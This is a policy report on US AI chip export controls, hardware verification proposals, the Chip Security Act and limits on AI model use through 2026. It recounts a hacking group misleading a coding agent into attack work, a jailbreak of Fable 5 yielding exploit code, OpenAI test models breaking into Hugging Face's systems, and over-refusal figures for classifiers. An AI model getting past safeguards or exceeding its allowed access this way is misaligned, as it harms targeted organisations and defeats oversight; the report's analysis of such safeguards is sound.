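The first version of the rule restricted only chips that met two conditions, one on arithmetic performance and one on link speed. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but had slower links, so they met only the first condition. Makers of GPS receivers, whose rule also joined conditions with "and", had often applied it more strictly than they had to, but Nvidia's customers wanted all the performance the rule allowed and would pay for it.

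The slower links did less than officials had hoped. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. In December 2024 it published how it had rewritten its software to use the links more efficiently. By then Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China. The bureau had concluded that some chips below the 2022 thresholds were nearly as good for training as those above them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around the link-speed threshold, which the bureau dropped in 2023.

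Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 thresholds. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and below that TPP it starts at a density of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Nvidia kept the density that low by using the H100's full-sized die with most of the arithmetic units switched off, so buyers paid for silicon they could not use. But the H20 kept fast links and had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a finished model answers questions, so the H20 was very good for that work.

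A company that designs a chip to just meet a threshold risks officials changing the threshold. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all, because of its memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had built or ordered and could no longer sell.

Officials see a risk in moving the limit slowly. When companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for more time before such rules took effect, it replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

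A designer could also lie about a chip's performance. Chip factories, which mostly make other firms' designs, must now presume that any advanced chip exceeds the performance limit and is meant for data centres. The bureau's 2025 text lets a factory set that presumption aside if a designer on an approved list vouches for the chip, or if the chip is within a limit of 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate the transistor count itself by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. For chips without high-speed memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Thresholds rarely have scheduled increases of this kind, which the National Academies' subpanel had wanted for computers in 1991.

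### The sales policy for China in December 2026

American policy then loosened. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 the president said he would allow the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now review applications to send China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, and still normally deny applications for faster chips. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, so this limit too seems to have been set to fit existing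 chips.

The new line comes with conditions that the old ones lacked:

- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders.
- China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch before it leaves the country, to confirm the advertised performance.

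In July 2026 the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales depended on more than American licences, because the Chinese government had been discouraging its companies from buying. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people familiar with the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster.

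Other rules got tighter. A limit on the speed of each chip does not stop a Chinese company from renting fast chips in another country, and such renting was largely unrestricted until November 2026. A new rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that linked data centres count as one. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, while the largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips.

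The rule also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips might be sent on from there. It formally removed most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden administration plan for worldwide licensing that the Commerce Department had declined to enforce since May 2025. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

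### Putting the limit inside the chip

A speed cap applies equally to hospitals and weapons laboratories. It does nothing about smuggling, since smugglers ship chips without the cap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is wide because nobody can count the smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how chips pass through many companies and countries, leaving a trail that the bureau has too few people to follow.

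Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into a chip to verify or restrict where or how it is used.

The simplest is location verification. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip look further away, so they can cause a false alarm but can't hide a smuggled chip. To cheat, a smuggler would have to get the key out of the chip and use it to answer from a machine in Singapore.

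This check only measures and reports, so on its own it is not a built-in limit, and neither is the radio identification that lets police find a drone's pilot. Operating licences would be a built-in limit, because a chip would stop or slow down without a valid signed permission, which might last for a set time or a set amount of work. A smuggled chip would therefore be useful for a few months at most.

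Under the remaining proposal, a chip would have fast links only to a fixed group of others, perhaps a few dozen, and slow links to everything else. The owner could run existing models or do scientific work at full speed, but could not join 20,000 chips into a cluster to train a very large model. The A800 and H800 had slower links to every other chip, which hurt small users as well.

### Narrower limits for wider trade

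Aarne, Fist and Withers argued for such mechanisms in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for CNAS. They said that broad export controls affect harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones and push both towards other suppliers, whereas a chip that could enforce conditions by itself would let officials control the uses they fear without restricting other trade. They stressed that much of the technology was already in use. iPhones refuse unauthorised software, and Google checks remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. They also said that these features would need hardening before anyone relied on them against a state that had physical possession of the chips, and that the scheme needed neither secret monitoring nor back doors.

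In 2023 the Commerce Department asked for ways to keep exported chips out of very large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms: Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items Otherwise Classified*, a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues (2024), examines operating licences that work without an internet connection, and fixed groups of chips. A chip with one of these mechanisms would be exempt from the thresholds, much as a GPS receiver with a speed cut-off stays off the arms list.

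*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposed putting a second processor beside each AI chip to check its work against a set of rules, with both inside a tamper-resistant case. The parties to an agreement could later change the rules together, since nobody knows yet which uses will matter most. The design would be open to inspection, so that a buyer in a rival country could confirm that the processor enforced the agreed rules and did nothing else. Two governments that distrusted each other could then use it to verify a treaty.

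The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, applies the same reasoning to location checks. It says that without them, officials must either restrict sales broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling.

These proposals are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | What it does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | the chip accepts only software that its maker has signed | on sale in data-centre chips |
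| Remote attestation | the chip proves its identity and the state of its software to a distant computer | on sale, including in the H100 |
| Location check by signal delay | sets a maximum distance between a chip and a known server | demonstrated on H100s |
| Operating licence | the chip stops or slows when its permission ends | proposal for AI chips, though Intel sells processors with features that a paid licence turns on |
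| Fixed group of chips | allows fast links only within the group | proposal |
| Rule-checking processor | checks each job against agreed rules | proposal |

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported the demonstration on H100s and called location checks one of the most promising solutions. The demonstration showed that the timing works, but because the chips' owner cooperated, it gives little evidence of how well a check resists a smuggler.

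These proposals also depend on officials relaxing the broad limits for chips that carry the narrow ones, which they have so far not offered to do. The H200 became exportable in 2026 without any such mechanism, on the basis of paperwork and laboratory tests. Chip makers may remember how quickly the 1996 bargain over longer encryption keys collapsed.

### Back doors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and cited American AI experts who said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

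Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a shutdown control wired into a chip is a single point of failure that criminals and hostile states would try to find. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, the government's attempt to keep a copy of every encryption key. He rejected the comparison with features for locating or erasing a phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls them and can turn them off.

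The security argument against remote shutdown is strong. Hospitals, banks and power companies will depend on these chips, and whoever obtained the signing key for operating licences could hold all of them to ransom. Attacks on leftover export-grade encryption had shown that others can exploit a weakness years after it was created for one government. Honest users would also lose the use of their computers if the office issuing the licences closed or quarrelled with their country.

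The objection that a built-in control could let someone switch chips off is much weaker against location checks, because a chip that answers a timing signal gives nobody that power. Part of the danger also exists already. Nvidia's chips accept firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a thief with the signing key could alter a great many of them. A new mechanism would add to this risk, but how much depends on its design, which is why proponents want the designs made public.

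The mechanisms may also be easier to defeat than their designers hope. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of modern processors. They used physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that a processor uses to prove it is genuine, and they showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protections for confidential computing. A smuggler would have the necessary physical access, but if every chip has its own key, the smuggler would have to repeat the work on each one. By contrast, one free program could unlock every exported Netscape browser.

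The dispute hurt the market for Nvidia's H20 chip before anyone had built the disputed features. In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on it. Beijing was also trying to build up its own chip industry, so the fear of back doors may have been partly a convenient argument, though one that American lawmakers had supplied.

Buyers elsewhere could also turn to other suppliers, as critics pointed out from the start. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by the 2022 rule. In May 2025 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He had an interest in blaming export controls, but by analysts' estimates Huawei's Ascend 910C did have about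 five times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia had been selling in China until the month before. However, controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many such chips China's factories can make. Until that changes, few countries can replace American chips in bulk, and a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil may well prefer a full-speed Nvidia chip that reports its location to a shortage. That preference would be much less certain if the chips also required operating licences.

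### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused on verifying where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require makers to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to put the requirement into force and would have required exporters to report any sign that someone had disabled the tracking.

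The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The new, looser text gives the department a year and allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular audits at the buyer's site. If the department chose physical measures, a company could comply without changing the chip. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, objects in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could put things in order before the inspector came.

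The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor who trained as a physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

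Nvidia had already announced software in December 2025 that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switch. The software could help honest operators notice missing chips. But smugglers will not install it, so it would serve the Act's purpose only if the law or the sales contract made it compulsory.

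The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July 2026 the sponsors expected to attach it to the Senate's version, along with two other bills on chips for China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. In mid-November negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and the final text was due in December. If the chip provisions survive unchanged, exporters may not have to secure any chips until late 2027. The requirement would probably not cover chips that stay in the foreign data centres where they already are.

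## Limits on how AI models may be used, 2023 to 2026

A chip cannot easily distinguish a hospital's calculations from a weapons laboratory's. An AI model has a better chance of telling such uses apart, because it has to process the wording of every request. Developers of large models have therefore tried to block particular uses while letting almost anyone use the technology, which the chip rules don't do.

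AI developers worry most about cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons. Both are hard to distinguish from lawful work. A security engineer looking for a flaw in a program to repair it may send a model exactly the same request as an intruder looking for a way in.

### Four layers and who can change them

Most developers combine four kinds of restriction. The easiest to impose is terms of use, in which customers agree not to use the model for hacking, weapons work and so on. The provider can close the account of anyone it catches breaking the terms. It can also rewrite them, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it dropped a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses. Downloadable models come with licences instead. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military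 chatbot on a Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised but could do little else, much like u-blox when its receivers were found in Russian drones.

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests by showing them many examples of what to decline, and the models learn to decline similar requests. The refusals are stored in the same billions of parameters as everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate component to lock. A model can also misjudge what a user is doing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article by two University of Surrey academics, a hacking group convinced Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 that the work was defensive testing. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions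 succeeded. Those figures come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look harmful. They are recognition limits, like the banknote detector in Photoshop. A developer can retrain a classifier in days without changing the main model.

With verified access, the provider checks who a customer is and then relaxes the other layers for that customer. The table shows who can alter each layer.

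| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use or licence | the provider, which can also see some breaches | the developer, which can see almost none |
| Trained refusals | the provider | anyone who trains the model further |
| Classifiers | the provider | whoever runs the model, who may leave them out |
| Verified access | the provider | nobody, since the user already has the whole model |

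### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model and the checks on its use run on the provider's computers, so the provider can tighten a classifier for every customer at once. Users can try to mislead the checks but cannot delete them, so nobody can release a free program that removes them for everyone, as Fortify did with the encryption limits in exported browsers.

A provider's restrictions on its customers do not cover its own tests, for which it can switch the checks off. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had been running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue" and blame the people who turned the safeguards down and isolated the environment badly.

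Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its parameters, including any refusals the developer trained into them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that further training can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that hosted models have the same weakness if the provider lets customers train their own versions. But the provider receives the customer's training data and can refuse the job.

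The size of some open-weight models restores some control over their use, at least for now. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it recommends running on 64 or more AI chips. Few people own that many, so most will rent the model from a hosting company, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit their use. The Little Tech Association, which represents American start-ups, made this point in a letter to the White House that month. But hosting companies don't have to do any of this unless a law or contract requires it, and a customer who dislikes one host's checks can choose another. Smaller open-weight models can run on an ordinary laptop, without a hosting company.

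### What classifiers stop and what they cost

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on classifiers. In early 2025 its researchers tested a set aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against 10,000 computer-written attacks. The model gave harmful answers to 86 per cent of the attacks without the classifiers and to 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing by 23.7 per cent.

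In January 2026 the company reported a design in which a light classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. This design refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth as much computing as a version that ran the heavier classifier on every exchange.

These rates are so low partly because the classifiers covered a narrow set of topics. The rates rose when Anthropic broadened the checks for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, because it considered the underlying model dangerous enough in cybersecurity and biology to need them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. One session can include many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry triggered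 the classifiers, including harmless ones.

A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user is told. As with Nvidia's mining limit, this makes the detector's mistakes less harmful.

The classifiers are likely to interrupt many legitimate users. If one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the classifiers interrupt 500 of those 10,000, at least 499 of the interrupted sessions belong to people with no bad intentions. The real number of attackers is unknown, but any plausible figure gives a similar result.

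Much of this overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. An attacker who uses a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, may then get answers only to those requests. The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected complaints.

The published tests of resistance are encouraging but limited. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks nearly everything, without finding one. Another testing firm sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic thinks that no model can be completely resistant, and aims to make jailbreaks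 slow and costly enough for its staff to notice them. The company chose which results to publish. The 1,000 hours of testing also equal only about six months' work for one person, which a government or a criminal group could easily exceed.

### Access for vetted security workers

These checks most hinder people who defend computer systems, because much of their work looks like an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen the checks for defenders they have vetted.

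By May 2026 OpenAI had three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated with a publicly known flaw in web software. When asked for a working demonstration of an attack, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered tools for detecting the flaw. The same model wrote the demonstration for an approved user. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group, would run it against a live system. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

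OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table summarises their terms in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | vetted adults and organisations for the Blue tier, approved organisations only for the Red tier | security professionals who pass a review, with individuals limited to the defence tier |
| What it unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals in work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red: also authorised attacks on the user's own systems, and some specialised models | fewer interruptions in work such as malware analysis, on models that include Mythos 5.1 |
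| Records | approval brings no exemption from the usual storage of data | storage is compulsory, except for some organisations with an exemption |

Approval does not remove all checks. At OpenAI the looser setting is off by default, and an administrator must turn it on for particular people or projects. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. The May scheme still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems for ordinary approved users. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, need a separate approval and can connect only from listed internet addresses.

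Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, whether or not the customer is in the programme. It says that it records every time an employee views the data, and that it does not train models on it. The stored traffic helps it spot attacks spread over many requests that are not suspicious individually. Because providers of hosted models rely partly on reviewing past traffic to defend against misuse, they cannot promise to track nobody, as the central banks could with their banknote detector.

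Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The same principle was used in 1997, when every exported browser already contained strong ciphers and server-gated cryptography unlocked them for approved banks. The banks kept their own records, whereas AI companies keep the records of what security firms do.

The main difference is that users cannot alter the check on a hosted model, so an outsider's best option is to take over an approved account. OpenAI therefore requires logins that resist phishing. Strict vetting is also better justified for AI models than it was for websites, because an intruder with an approved account could attack someone else, whereas a shop that got 128-bit encryption without permission protected its customers better.

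OpenAI says no purchase or contract guarantees access. Like VeriSign in the 1990s, it therefore has power over which businesses can work properly. A small security firm that OpenAI turns down has no regulator to appeal to.

The approval tier that OpenAI requires also rises as models improve. Blue approval is enough to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval. The most capable models have the strictest conditions, and older ones have looser conditions. This is roughly the moving threshold that the National Academies' subpanel wanted for supercomputers in 1991.

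### Compute thresholds in law

Several lawmakers have used the number of additions and multiplications in a model's training as a warning sign, because new models appear every month and the dangerous ones cannot be listed by name. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, which is realistic for a long training run, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to do 10^25 operations.

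| Rule | Operations in training | What follows | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | developers report their training and safety tests to the government | ended in January 2025 |
| US framework for AI diffusion, January 2025 | 10^26 | a licence to export the weights of closed models | not enforced |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | a presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | in force |
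| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23 | a sign that the model is general-purpose, with lighter duties such as documentation | in use |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | duties to report critical safety incidents and, for the largest developers, to publish a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |

No rule now in force makes a model refuse anything or stops a developer from training one. A GPS receiver shuts down above 18,000 metres, whereas a developer whose model passes 10^25 training operations faces paperwork and inspections. The European Commission can restrict a model that breaks the rules, but only if officials decide to. The thresholds in these laws are therefore closer to the old export lists, where a number decided which rules applied, than to built-in limits.

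These thresholds become outdated faster than key lengths did. In the 1990s a key lost about one bit of effective strength every 18 months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, showing that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. After three years, or four and a half halvings, a developer could now match a model trained at that threshold in 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 operations, some 23 times fewer. The estimate is rough, and if the halving took 14 months, the slow end of Epoch's range, the factor would be about six.

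Compute thresholds can also become too low over time. Hardly any model exceeded 10^25 training operations in 2023, but Epoch had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. A threshold meant to cover a few exceptional models covers ordinary ones after a few years, as happened with the American limits on supercomputers. Weak encryption keys never had this problem, since 40-bit keys never became too strong to permit.

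A developer can also improve a finished model with little additional computing. Tech Policy Press calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" because further training can add abilities without using enough computing to reach a threshold. Gomes notes a similar gap in the EU's guidelines, under which someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing the safeguards takes too little computing to count as a significant change.

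However, an outdated number in a law is easier to replace than an outdated key length. The 40-bit modes stayed in software long after the rule ended, but no model has the 10^25 threshold built into it. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Developers of models above it may argue that their models pose no such risk. California's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Officials may act too slowly, but a late change would not leave old products in use with a dangerous setting.

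### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The American government intervened in June 2026 without using any compute threshold. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending important software. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos models through the programme, according to Fortune (2026).

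In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, including customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Its other models stayed available.

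The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended because Amazon researchers had reported getting past the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow jailbreak and objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any company. Anthropic later tested other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

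That is a strong argument if the tests were fair, because a limit is pointless when people can get the blocked help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The government did not publish detailed reasons, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

On 26 June the department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks other techniques. Anthropic also says that the classifier flags more harmless requests during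 routine programming, so the government's concern led to more interruptions for lawful programmers.

Nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily people can find it.

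The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a user of a hosted model receives only its answers. The Harvard Law Review blog argued that the department was stretching the rules, since it had previously said that potential access to information does not count as a release. The obvious alternative was to put the model on a control list, but the entry for model weights belonged to the diffusion framework, which the administration had abandoned in 2025.

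In the 1990s, Netscape could not tell Americans from foreigners on its website either, so it offered everyone the version of its browser with weaker encryption. Both companies found it easier to treat every customer as foreign. However, Netscape had months to prepare a version with a shorter key, while Anthropic had hours. Netscape's customers also kept the copies they already had, but Anthropic's customers had no copies.

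### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing models, and called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and that developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Measuring ability directly avoids relying on compute thresholds, which become outdated. But developers cannot know a secret threshold in advance, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

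After 12 June few people considered the framework voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. In July the administration approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

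Some critics suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had been in dispute with Anthropic since February and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action on Mythos may have been legitimate but warns that a secret process would let a president favour friends. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its formulas for chips, so Nvidia can calculate whether a chip needs a licence, but an AI developer cannot do this for a model.

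The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

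### Chinese open-weight models

American controls on hosted models matter less if people can download an equally capable model from elsewhere. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies alike were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later could take years. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models.

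Older export policy treated foreign availability as a reason to relax a control, while the House chairs treated it as a danger in itself. Both positions make sense because they concern different harms. An American company that uses a Chinese model may become dependent on it or inherit a hidden flaw, whether or not American controls work.

The best evidence on the older question, whether an equivalent is available, comes from a test of Kimi K3 by the British and American government institutes, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. In 41 tasks that involved attacking recent flaws in a browser's software, the model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out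 of ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven.

Kimi K3 was clearly behind at hacking, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. Anthropic says its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an unapproved user with bad intentions, the weaker open model may have been more useful than the stronger hosted one. The hosted limits still keep such a user from getting the stronger model's extra ability. That gap was large in July 2026 and has to stay large for the limits to be worth their drawbacks.

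### Arguments from the old cases

Writers on both sides use the history of earlier limits to predict what will happen to those on AI. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on three precedents in asking how countries without their own leading AI companies should protect themselves, now that Washington has shown it can cut off access overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski first compare controls on AI models with the American controls on encryption. They write that the encryption controls failed because software and knowledge spread at almost no cost, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. The comparison fits open-weight models well, since anyone with a copy of published weights can make more, as with PGP, but it fits hosted models badly because customers have nothing to copy. "Failed" is also too strong even for encryption, since the National Research Council's committee found that the controls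 had slowed its use. Woodward and Rogoyski come close to this view when they answer the objection that controls on models are futile, arguing that even a restriction that eventually fails can lock a country out for months or years.

Cost is another difference. One programmer in Australia could write a full-strength version of SSL because the mathematics was public and a personal computer was enough. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so knowing the method isn't enough. The eight-month halving lowers this barrier for any given level of ability, but a country relying on it would always be about a year behind the leading models.

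The satellite precedent is selective availability, the deliberate blurring of the civilian GPS signal. RAND's researchers warned in 1995 that it encouraged rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing the signal led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to produce similar duplication, even among allies. A hosted model resembles the GPS signal in that one operator can degrade or withdraw it for everyone at any time.

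However, fear of denial was only one reason for those systems. Governments also wanted military independence and the industry itself, and the Soviet Union had begun GLONASS during the Cold War. Galileo offered its first services in 2016, 16 years after the blurring ended. A satellite system also keeps its value for a long time, whereas a leading model needs replacing within months. Woodward and Rogoyski's survey of national programmes finds no country besides the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier models. Their evidence suggests a different reaction from the one to GPS. Most countries will probably keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve, which costs far less than building a Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this, and add that governments should store the weights themselves, because a website that distributes them can also close.

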